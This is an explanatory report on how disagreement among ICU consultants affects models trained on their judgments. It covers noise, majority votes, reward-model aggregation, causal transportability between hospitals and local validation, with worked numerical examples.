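Experts often contradict themselves. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which surgeons judged 19 test cases more than once. In eight of the cases, 20 to 29% of the surgeons reversed their opinion, and in four others the share was higher. If we take the middle of each reported range, a surgeon reversed about 23% of the time, while two surgeons picked at random would have differed about 32% of the time. By this rough estimate, more than two-thirds of the disagreement between surgeons was individual inconsistency. People who label text answer inconsistently about 25% of the time, according to a finding cited in *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens,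 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among them.

The direction of the disagreements can also show whether a difference in thresholds explains them all. If two consultants estimate risk identically and differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one will never discharge a patient whom the other would keep. In the table above, the consultants disagree about 30 patients. Only the first would discharge 20 of them, and only the second would discharge the other ten, so something other than a threshold must explain at least those ten. If these other causes produce equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, they explain about 20 of the 30, leaving about ten that a difference in thresholds could explain.

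McNemar's test shows whether an imbalance is larger than chance would produce. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives (20 − 10)² / 30 = 3.3 and a p-value of 0.07. That is weak evidence, but the same proportions in 200 patients would give a p-value of 0.01.

Even a clear imbalance doesn't prove that the norms differ, because exaggerated risk estimates would also produce one. A study that Dlugos and colleagues include provides stronger evidence that they do. Some critical care physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case or how much they expected the patient to benefit, so beliefs about the benefit are unlikely to explain the difference.

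Hospital A can also ask for reasons. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 61 of 64 physicians agreed that the risk of readmission was important in deciding on discharge, but only 47 agreed that bed availability was. A unit whose staff disagree about bed availability could easily have two thresholds for discharge.

Short answers may not show whether experts disagree about facts or about values. In *The ICUPASS Study* (Chacko, Kanna and colleagues, 2026), 47 senior doctors in the English West Midlands rated how likely they would be to admit each of ten invented patients to intensive care. A panel of eight consultants had classed one patient as a clear admission, yet the middle half of the doctors' ratings for that patient spanned six points on a ten-point scale. The most common reason these doctors and their colleagues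 gave for refusing a patient was "futility". This could mean that treatment would not work, which is a factual belief, or that the likely benefit was too small to be worth it, which is a value judgement.

Respondents also said they would be less likely to admit patients if resources were unlimited. Chacko and colleagues suggest that intensive care now takes in patients whom a well-staffed ward could manage. Some respondents may also have misread the question.

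Hospital A can also let its experts discuss their method and see which disagreements disappear. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, had at least three specialists examine each photograph of an eye. The specialists disagreed on 39% of diagnoses before a meeting about how to annotate difficult images, and on 23% afterwards. They did not relabel the earlier images, so differences between the earlier and later images may explain part of the fall. Disagreement that ends once everybody uses the same image filters was probably noise. But a meeting can pressure a minority into giving up its norm, so the hospital should record everyone's answers beforehand.

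### Eleven consultants in Glasgow

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examined how disagreement among experts affects models trained on their judgments. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record contained six figures: two drug doses, the oxygen supplied, blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. These records came from patients' last hour in intensive care, half from patients who left alive and half from patients who died there.

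The abstract gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for the Glasgow records, most likely for the consultants' own grades. On the Swiss records, the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and Fleiss' kappa, which is fairer to compare with the Glasgow figure, was 0.236. The models therefore seem to disagree more than the consultants who trained them. With only 60 examples, a few unusual grades can change a model considerably.

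The models agreed less about patients who left alive (kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267). Sylolypavan and colleagues infer that clinicians may agree more about death than about discharge. But these kappas compare the models rather than the clinicians themselves, and the consultants had given few E grades for the models to learn from. The gap still appeared when the researchers used five hourly readings for each patient, with kappas of 0.21 for discharge and 0.33 for death under one scoring method, and 0.29 and 0.58 under another.

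The researchers then trained a model on the majority grade of all eleven consultants, and it scored 0.254 on F1. Next they kept only the consultants whose grades were "learnable", meaning that a model trained on some of a consultant's grades scored above 0.7 when it predicted the rest. A model trained on the majority grade of these consultants scored 0.438, better than almost every consultant's own model. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check learnability before they seek a consensus.

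The scoring makes this conclusion doubtful. The researchers treated A as a prediction that the patient would leave alive within the hour and E as a prediction of death, so B, C and D always counted as wrong. F1, as they averaged it, is therefore the share of correct answers. A model that answered A every time would have scored 0.5, higher than either majority model, so some of the improvement may come from giving extreme grades more often.

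The test with hourly readings supports this suspicion. When the researchers counted an average grade of C or better as leaving alive, the learnable consultants' majority model was only slightly ahead of the other. The correlation between a consultant's learnability and the model's score in Bern fell from 0.51 in the first test to −0.51.

Leaving alive is also not a neutral standard, because doctors in Bern decided when those patients left. A Glasgow consultant who would have kept one of them longer may have been applying a stricter norm, but the test counts that decision as an error.

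Dropping the less learnable consultants may also remove a legitimate norm. A rule that applies to three patients in 60 is hard for a model to learn, so a consultant who always follows it can look erratic. Consultants can also be equally learnable and still disagree. One of the most learnable consultants gave 3% of the records a C, while another gave 37% a C, and kappa between their models was 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues accept that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, and that a majority vote can lose them. No consultant graded a record twice, so it is unclear from the study how much of their disagreement was occasion noise. The researchers plan to include repeated cases in later work.

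### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting works well against occasion noise. If three consultants each apply the same rule correctly 80% of the time, and their slips are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

A majority vote treats norms differently. Suppose eleven consultants estimate every risk correctly but have different thresholds. The majority will keep a patient whenever the risk reaches the sixth-lowest threshold, so the vote always matches the decision of the consultant with the median threshold, however far the other thresholds are from it. Or suppose that seven of the eleven would discharge a low-risk patient on the day the ventilator comes off, and four would wait. The label for every such patient is then "discharge", and a model trained on these labels cannot learn that four consultants disagreed. If Hospital B's staff also prefer to wait, the model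 will not show them that some of A's consultants agree. The four may even be right, since Xu and Jurgens note that the true experts on a complex task can be in the minority.

### Reward models and the Borda count

Reward models combine conflicting answers differently. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects labellers' choices but is not an input to the model. This usually includes the labeller's identity and any norm that only some labellers follow. The paper proves that if labellers compare every pair of options equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average share of labellers who prefer it to each of the others.

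Suppose Hospital A's consultants compare three plans for a patient: the ward, a step-down unit with closer monitoring, and another day in intensive care. Sixty percent rank the ward first, the step-down unit second and intensive care last. The other 40% rank the step-down unit first, intensive care second and the ward last. Each row of the table shows how many consultants prefer one plan to each of the others.

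| Plan | Over the ward | Over the step-down unit | Over intensive care | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Step-down unit | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Intensive care | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The step-down unit gets the highest score, although 60% of the consultants prefer the ward. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula puts the step-down unit about 0.3 points ahead of the ward, which implies that 58% of consultants prefer it, when only 40% do. The step-down unit wins because everyone prefers it to intensive care. If the consultants had compared only the ward and the step-down unit, the ward would have won. Two hospitals whose consultants hold identical views could therefore get different rankings because they asked about different plans.

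Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the step-down unit last, its Borda count would fall to 40% and the ward would come first.

The count also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value when the chatbot includes this information, and the other 20% gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the information out.

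They prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking does match the averages if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. Occasion noise may come close to meeting this condition, but a norm about ventilators does not, because it counts against only some plans.

### Modelling disagreement instead of removing it

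Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. They use these ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from hidden context. They tested this on data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. In another version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

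Mixing the two criteria lowered r² in both versions, but no fixed value of r² is enough to identify a mixture. An r² of 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from a single criterion in the other. To detect a mixture, Hospital A would have to compare r² for all its consultants with r² for smaller groups of them.

An ordinary reward model turns a 60 to 40 split into a small gap in scores, whether the consultants hold strong opposing views or all find the choice close. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicting a range of scores solves only part of the problem. Doubling every average score and the spread around it leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so one cannot compare the size of the spread at two hospitals. The doubling also leaves r² unchanged.

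Fang and colleagues' remedy is to ask whether each response passes a low bar, such as "acceptable", and whether it passes a high one, such as "good". Suppose the bars are set at scores of 0 and 1, and scores follow a bell curve. If 84% of consultants consider a plan acceptable and 50% consider it good, its scores must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. On four datasets with divided preferences, the method predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tested. However, they took many of the extra answers from other reward models or from language models, which could bring outside norms into Hospital A. It would be better for the hospital's consultants to answer the two questions themselves.

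A predicted range still doesn't show who disagrees with whom, so developers need to keep each labeller's answers separate. Xu and Jurgens describe older methods that assume every case has one true answer and estimate how often each labeller gets it wrong. These methods would treat a consultant who follows a minority norm as unreliable. Newer methods predict each labeller's answers, usually sharing some information across labellers, which helps when each has judged only a few cases. Grouping people by age or gender is less dependable, because these attributes often don't predict how an individual will label.

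*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups labellers by how often they agree with one another and models each group. At Hospital A, this might separate the seven consultants who discharge patients on the day the ventilator comes off from the four who wait. But consultants who share a mistaken belief about risk would also form a group, so Hospital A would still need the consultants' reasons and risk estimates to know whether the two groups hold different norms. If they do, Hospital B could start from the group whose norm is closer to its own, or weight the two groups differently.

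## Writing down how two sites differ and deriving what carries over

If Hospital B gives more weight to Hospital A's lenient consultants because most of its own are lenient, it assumes that lenient consultants at the two hospitals make the same decisions. Hospital B cannot confirm this from A's data, so before using the model, it should write down where the hospitals may differ and work out which of A's results would still hold.

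The method for working out what carries over between sites comes from research on medical trials. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers often list the threats to generalising a result but rarely state the conditions that would make it safe. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their own method starts from explicit assumptions and derives what follows.

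### Los Angeles and New York

In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the results for each age group from Los Angeles and average them using New York's ages:

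P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ_z means a sum over all age groups. The expression do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as in a trial, instead of observing who chooses it.

Suppose the treatment cures 60% of younger people and 30% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, treating everyone there would cure 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. If only 40% of New Yorkers are younger, the figure for New York is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%.

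Demographers have reweighted figures like this for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim's second example shows that it isn't always correct. Suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded language proficiency, which is related to age and has no effect of its own on the treatment or the outcome. The two cities have different levels of proficiency, for which there are two possible explanations:

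- New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but acquire language skills earlier. The treatment then works equally well in both cities, and the researchers should carry over the 51% unchanged. Reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error.
- New Yorkers are older. The 51% is then wrong, and the correct figure depends on ages that nobody recorded.

The data on treatment, outcome and proficiency could be identical under both explanations. The researchers therefore cannot choose a formula by comparing the two cities' data more closely and have to know why the cities differ.

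### Selection diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Pearl and Bareinboim turn this into a selection diagram by adding nodes, marked S, that show where two populations may differ. An S node points to a variable if that variable might depend differently on its causes in the two populations, or if the unrecorded factors that affect it might be distributed differently.

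In the first example, an S node points to age. No S node points to the outcome, which encodes the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both places. If the places differ only in that New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the S node points to proficiency instead. Someone who draws an S node to every variable assumes nothing about what the two places share, and so cannot use anything from the first place in the second.

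Pearl and Bareinboim define transportability for researchers who have observations and experimental results from the source but only observations from the target. A relation, such as the effect of x on y, is transportable if the researchers can compute a unique value for it at the target from these data, whichever causal model consistent with the selection diagram is correct.

Two cases are simple. A relation is directly transportable if it is the same at both sites, like the effect of the treatment within each age group. It is trivially transportable if researchers can work it out using only observations from the target site.

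The reweighting formula covers many of the remaining cases. It is correct if the researchers have recorded a set of characteristics z that precede the treatment and are "S-admissible". This means that once somebody has set the treatment and we know z, learning a person's city would tell us nothing more about the outcome. Formally, y must be independent of S given z and x in the diagram after removing all arrows into x. Age is S-admissible in the first example. Language proficiency is not under either explanation in the second, because two people with the same proficiency may differ in age depending on their city.

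### From treatments to judgments

Pearl and Bareinboim write about treatments, and the application to experts' judgments that follows is this report's own. Presenting case x to an expert is the treatment, the expert's judgment j is the outcome, and the expert's norm n is a covariate, as age was before. The expression do(x) now means giving the case to an expert at random, so that experts do not choose which cases they see. The formula becomes

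P*(j | do(x)) = Σ_n P(j | do(x), n) P*(n)

A simple diagram for the two hospitals is

case x → estimated risk e → judgment j ← norm n

The consultant estimates the risk from the case and then decides according to a norm. What Hospital B can use from Hospital A depends on where the S node points.

| How Hospital B differs | S points to | What carries over from A | What B must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
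| It sees a different mix of patients | x | Discharge rate for each kind of patient | Its mix of patients |
| Its consultants follow the same norms in different proportions | n | Discharge rate for each kind of patient under each norm | The share of its consultants who follow each norm |
| Its consultants estimate risk differently | e | Discharge rate at each estimated risk | Its consultants' risk estimates |
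| Its consultants turn risk estimates into decisions differently | j | Risk estimates for each kind of patient | Its consultants' decisions |

### Only the mix of patients differs

Suppose for now that both hospitals follow the same norms. A's consultants discharge 90% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. If 60% of A's cases are mild, A discharges 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% overall. If only 30% of B's cases are mild, B discharges 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. Someone who compared only the overall rates might conclude that B is stricter, although both hospitals would make the same decision about any given patient.

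Here the S node points to x. Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers can ignore such a node when transferring the effect of x, because random assignment removes whatever normally determines who gets which treatment. The rates of 90% and 20% are therefore directly transportable. B needs to know its own mix of patients only to calculate the overall rate.

A model's accuracy can still change. Suppose A's model matches the consultants on 95% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. It would be right 89% of the time at A, but 84.5% of the time at B, which has more severe cases. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the general version of this calculation, which averages the model's errors over the target's mix of cases.

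All this holds only if "mild" means the same thing at both hospitals. If B's mild patients are sicker than A's, the 90% is too high for them. So the description of a case must include everything the consultants respond to.

### The mix of norms differs

Now suppose that both hospitals have strict and lenient consultants. Of the patients who came off a ventilator less than a day ago, strict consultants discharge 40% and lenient ones 80%. Both kinds of consultant discharge some of these patients and keep others because the patients differ in other ways.

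Hospital A has seven strict consultants, who discharge 40% of these patients, and three lenient ones, who discharge 80%, so its overall rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%. Hospital B has two strict consultants and eight lenient ones, so its predicted rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%. Copying A's rate would underestimate B's by 20 percentage points.

The norm is S-admissible here if strict consultants at B would also discharge 40% of these patients, and lenient ones 80%. B then needs no labelled cases of its own, only a count of how many of its consultants are strict, which it can get by asking them or by giving them some shared cases.

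B can apply the same weights to individual patients. If Hospital A trains one model on its strict consultants' labels and another on its lenient consultants' labels, B can weight the first model's predicted probability at 20% and the second's at 80%. If B's managers required everyone to follow the lenient norm, the weights would be 0% and 100%, and the predicted discharge rate would be 80%. B can't do any of this if A kept only the majority vote on each case.

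### Hospital type as a stand-in for the norm

People may record something easier in place of the norm, such as whether a hospital is a teaching hospital. Suppose 80% of consultants at teaching hospitals in A's region are strict, compared with 30% at general hospitals. With the same discharge rates as before, teaching hospitals would discharge 48% of patients just off a ventilator, and general hospitals would discharge 68%.

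Hospital B is a teaching hospital in another region, where only half the consultants at such hospitals are strict. Its rate is 60%, so the 48% from A's region would be wrong. The type of hospital is like language proficiency in New York: it has no effect of its own on the decision and is only related to something that does. Written in the same way as Pearl and Bareinboim's derivation for language proficiency, the rate for a given type of hospital is

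P*(j | do(x), type) = Σ_n P(j | do(x), n) P*(n | type)

The first factor carries over, but the second depends on how norms and hospital types are related in B's region. Data on hospital types in both regions would not show that this relationship had changed.

### Differences in estimated risk

The treatment may also affect the variable that differs between the two places. In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, a drug changes the level of a marker in the blood, which in turn affects a disease. The cities differ only in how the marker responds to the drug. If no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and the marker, the correct formula is

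P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are now the marker levels among New Yorkers who take the drug, instead of the levels in the whole city.

In the hospital diagram, the estimated risk has the same position as the marker. Suppose consultants at both hospitals discharge patients whose estimated risk is below 5%, but B's consultants tend to give elderly patients higher estimates than A's do. For one patient, 60% of A's consultants and 30% of B's estimate a risk below 5%. The formula combines A's decisions at each estimated risk with B's estimates, and predicts that 30% of B's consultants would discharge the patient. To use the formula, B would have to collect its consultants' estimates but not their decisions.

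### A norm that is missing from the source

In the running example, the formula requires the rate at which consultants who follow B's 10% rule discharge each kind of patient. We cannot get this rate from A's labels because no consultant at A follows that rule.

Suppose B's written rule requires discharging patients with a 7% risk, but its consultants may follow an unwritten norm and keep them. A's labels would be the same either way, so only labels from B can show which they do. If B has reliable risk estimates, it can work out what its written rule requires for each patient without using A's decisions, but this would not show whether its consultants follow the rule.

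In the diagram, the S node now points to the judgment. If B assigns patients to consultants by a rota, the discharge rates are trivially transportable, because B can read them from its own records. A's risk estimates may still be useful if A recorded them and the two groups of consultants estimate risk the same way.

Without a rota, B's records may not be enough either. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) for a diagram in which a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, and an S node points to the outcome. Their proof describes two models that match on all the available data but give different results for the target.

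A hospital version of the proof could have two kinds of patient and equal numbers of two kinds of consultant. Each consultant normally sees only one kind of patient. At A, consultants keep the patients they normally see, and an experiment shows that they would discharge the other kind. At B, consultants discharge the patients they normally see, but nobody has run an experiment. Assigning B's patients at random would lead to a discharge rate of 100% if its consultants would also discharge the other kind, and 50% if they would keep them. All the data from both hospitals fit either possibility, so B would have to assign some patients at random to find out.

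### Knowing that no formula exists

Hospital B may fail to find a formula even though one exists. Bareinboim and Pearl provide an algorithm that determines whether one exists. Given a selection diagram, it either returns a correct formula or finds a pattern of arrows, called an s-hedge, that proves there is none. They also prove that the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), is complete for this purpose, meaning that if a formula exists, it can be derived using these rules and ordinary probability.

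This guarantee depends on the diagram being correct. It applies when researchers can run any experiment at the source but can only observe the target, and they assume nothing about the shape of the relationships. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis for this reason. Researchers who assume more, for example that an effect always goes in one direction, can sometimes transfer more.

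### Bounds when there is no exact answer

Suppose again that A has seven strict consultants and three lenient ones, but that its records do not show who made each decision. A knows only that it discharges 52% of patients who have just come off a ventilator. If s and l are the unknown discharge rates of strict and lenient consultants, then

0.7s + 0.3l = 52%

B's discharge rate is 0.2s + 0.8l, where s and l are the rates at which strict and lenient consultants discharge these patients. If lenient consultants discharge all of them, s must be about 31%, and B's rate is 86%. If they discharge none, s must be about 74%, and B's rate is 15%. We can therefore conclude from A's records only that B's rate is between 15% and 86%. If we assume that lenient consultants discharge at least as many of these patients as strict ones do, the lower limit rises to 52%.

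This is an example of partial transportability. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines a causal effect as partially transportable if the data and the diagram confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1. A range of 15% to 86% therefore qualifies, although it would hardly help B plan its beds. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that collecting more data from the source does not remove this uncertainty.

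They use the same idea to find the largest error that a classifier could have at a new site. Their method searches through the causal models that reproduce the source data and share the mechanisms that the diagram marks as common to the sites. It then reports the highest error in any of these models. In one simulated example, they compared three classifiers trained to predict a label with ten direct causes:

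| What the classifier uses | Error at first source | Error at second source | Error at one new site | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and a clue that varies between sites | 1% | 4% | 49% | 90% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A consequence of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

The first classifier performed best at both source sites but could perform worst elsewhere. The third did well everywhere because the diagram included the assumption that the consequence arises the same way at every site. Predicting from causes is therefore not always safer than predicting from consequences.

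In another test, classifiers had to decide whether a handwritten digit was five or higher. The researchers coloured the digits so that the colour matched the answer 90% of the time at one source and 80% at the other. At a new site, the colour could have any relationship to the answer. An ordinary classifier had learned to rely on colour, so it could be wrong about 95% of the time at such a site. Two methods designed for new sites could be wrong 65% and 90% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. A classifier trained to keep its highest possible error rate low got that rate down to about 25%, the best achievable. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because only their method used the diagram.

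### Combining several source sites

Data from another source hospital can turn a range into an exact answer. Suppose Hospital C has equal numbers of strict and lenient consultants, discharges 60% of patients just off a ventilator, and does not record who made each decision either. C's records alone narrow B's rate only to between 36% and 84%. But if strict and lenient consultants behave the same way at A and C, only one pair of rates fits both hospitals, s = 40% and l = 80%, so B's rate is 72%.

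Averaging A's 52% and C's 60% would give 56%, which is too low. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, criticises conventional methods of combining studies for "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes breaking the desired relation into parts, each transportable from at least one source. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, review this and related ways of combining datasets collected under different conditions.

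Hospital B could use this approach to get the norm that A lacks from another hospital. If a fourth hospital also follows a 10% rule, B might combine A's risk estimates with the fourth hospital's decisions at each estimated risk. B would have to assume that its own consultants estimate risk as A's do and apply the rule as the fourth hospital's do.

### A bound from learning theory

Machine-learning researchers have also studied transfer without causal diagrams. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on a classifier's error at the target. If we leave out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is

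ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The classifier is h, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of cases at the source and the target on which it disagrees with the local labels. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the cases at the two sites differ. Researchers can estimate it without labels, by training another classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any available classifier achieves.

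The joint error, λ, grows when the two sites label the same case differently. Suppose that Hospitals A and B see identical mixes of patients and that, as before, their rules conflict for 15% of them. Any classifier that sees only the patient's record must be wrong about each of these patients at one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 15%. A model that copies A perfectly has no error at A and 15% error at B, so λ is exactly 15%. Because the divergence is zero, the limit on this model's error at B is also 15%, which matches its actual error.

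Checking only the first two terms, both zero here, could badly mislead Hospital B. To estimate λ, it would need labels from both hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues expect differences in labelling to be small in practice. In one of their examples, a company adapts a spam filter to a new user, assuming that people generally agree about what spam is. That assumption does not hold for two hospitals with different discharge rules.

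λ can be large even when the two hospitals' norms are the same, either because the records leave out something that consultants at both hospitals noticed or because the consultants are inconsistent. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove a related limit whose last term depends only on the difference between the two sites' labelling rules. The term is the smaller of two figures, how far the rules differ on the source's cases and how far they differ on the target's. For A and B the term is again 15%. It would be zero if only the mix of patients differed.

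Zhao and colleagues also show that making two sites look alike can make transfer worse. In their example, each case is a number. Source cases lie between −1 and 0, and target cases between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for numbers between −½ and 1½ and 0 for the rest, so a single rule labels every case at both sites correctly. Adding 1 to every source case and subtracting 1 from every target case makes both sets lie between 0 and 1 and look the same, but any given number then has opposite labels at the two sites. A classifier that labels a number correctly at one site gets it wrong at the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%.

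They found signs of a similar problem in tests that transferred digit classifiers between datasets with different proportions of each digit. As training made the datasets look more alike, accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly and then gradually fell. This is a reason to be cautious about domain-invariant reward models, which developers train to ignore differences between sites.

When norms differ, it may be better to tell the model which hospital it is advising. One classifier could then apply a 5% rule at A and a 10% rule at B, which would reduce λ to zero. The limit would be no more reassuring, however, because adding the hospital's name to the inputs would increase the divergence. The model would also still need information from B to learn B's rule.

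### When nobody knows the true diagram

The causal methods depend on a selection diagram, and nobody at either hospital can be sure that it is right. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that users need enough background knowledge to say, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, but they reply that any principled attempt to draw causal conclusions from observational data requires similar knowledge. Bareinboim and Pearl add that the analysis is mainly useful for showing what one must assume and how sensitive the conclusions are to what one does not know.

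Hospitals make assumptions about how two sites differ even if they don't draw a diagram. If Hospital B installs Hospital A's model unchanged and expects it to match B's own consultants, B is assuming that norms and risk estimates are the same at both hospitals. B's managers would see that this is false if they wrote it down.

The reply is less convincing when the knowledge does not exist. Pearl and Bareinboim concede elsewhere in the paper that saying which mechanisms two populations share takes more knowledge than drawing the causal diagram for one of them. The hospitals' unwritten norms make shared mechanisms especially hard to identify. As the language example shows, two diagrams can fit the same data and give different answers, so a hospital that chooses the wrong diagram may get a precise but wrong figure.

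Researchers who use these methods often leave their assumptions unstated. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations*, found 20 studies that applied the methods to a practical question, most using medical trials. Only four presented a causal diagram, and 12 reported no specific approach to choosing which characteristics to adjust for. Three tested whether the outcome depended on those characteristics in the same way in both populations, a test that requires outcome data from the target population.

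Some statisticians prefer multilevel models. In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), Andrew Gelman finds such problems easier to think about this way. Such a model could treat each hospital's discharge rate as a variation on a common average and estimate from the data how much hospitals vary. This avoids having to declare in advance that a rate is either the same at two hospitals or possibly different. But estimating the variation takes data from several hospitals, and Hospital B has labels from only one. B would also have to assume that it resembles the hospitals in the data, which is doubtful if none of them has a 10% rule.

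If Hospital B has only A's labels, it can reduce the risk by adding an S node wherever it is unsure. An S node means only that the hospitals might differ, so adding an unnecessary one means B needs some extra data, whereas leaving out a necessary one can make the answer wrong. B can also check the result on a small scale. If the formula predicts that its consultants will discharge 72% of patients just off a ventilator, and they discharge 50 of the next 100 such patients, the diagram or one of the figures B put into the formula is probably wrong.

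## Testing the model at the new site: lessons from hospital prediction models

Hospital B can use a selection diagram to predict how Hospital A's model will behave, but the prediction may be wrong. B should therefore test the model on its own patients, which is called local validation. Most hospitals that have done this were testing models that predict outcomes, such as sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Their methods also work for a model trained on judgments, with some changes.

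### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on current cases but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials because they show how a model behaves in new conditions without affecting care. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* places them after tests on old records and before use at the bedside. Hiding the output also protects the comparison with B's consultants. If they saw the advice "keep", some would follow it, and the model would appear to agree with them more than it does.

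The trial should cover the patients for whom B intends to use the model. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) criticise the common practice of testing models on whatever dataset is convenient. B would learn little about its own unit from a good result on a public research database.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance, so B will have to write much of the plan itself. Before anyone looks at the results, the plan should state what counts as a case, what B will compare the model's advice with, and how much error B will accept.

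### Comparing the advice with outcomes and with local judgments

B can compare the model's advice with its consultants' decisions, with what happened to the patients, or with both. The decisions include the consultants' mistakes, and B can see how a discharge turned out only for the patients it discharged.

The two comparisons are more useful together. Suppose B's consultants discharge 150 patients whom the model would keep. B's records, unlike A's, can show how these patients fare after discharge. If about ten of them (7%) die or return to intensive care within 48 hours, that is what we would expect if A uses a 5% threshold and B a 10% threshold. If only one does, the model is probably too cautious for B's patients even by A's standard.

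The acceptable error rate should depend on how often experts agree with each other. Wu and colleagues' model agreed with physicians at its own institution on 84.5% of patient-days, so a hospital that demanded 95% would reject a model that performed just as well there. B could give two of its consultants the same cases and require the model to agree with each of them nearly as often as they agree with each other.

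### How many cases to collect

Suppose B expects about 80% agreement and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected agreement, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, n is 246. Halving the margin to 2.5 percentage points would take four times as many cases, about 984. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so decisions about one patient on six mornings provide less information than decisions about six patients.

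If B finds 80% agreement in 246 cases, the true figure is probably between 75% and 85%. That would be enough if B had set its minimum at 75%, but not at 80%.

B can learn much less from the same 246 cases about the patients on whom the two hospitals' rules conflict. If these patients make up 15% of the total, B will have only about 37 of them, and the margin of error for that group could be as wide as 16 points. B could deliberately collect more cases of this kind and report them separately.

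Testing predictions of rare outcomes takes more patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. If 5.5% of discharged patients die or return, as in Wu and colleagues' main group, B would need to follow about 1,800 to 3,600 discharges.

### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

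A model can rank patients correctly by risk but still estimate their risks wrongly. Even if the estimates are accurate, the model's threshold may not suit the hospital. B therefore needs to check the ranking, the estimates and the threshold separately.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients who returned to intensive care had scores of 12 and 6, and three who did not had scores of 8, 4 and 2. The returning patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, and it would stay the same if every score were doubled.

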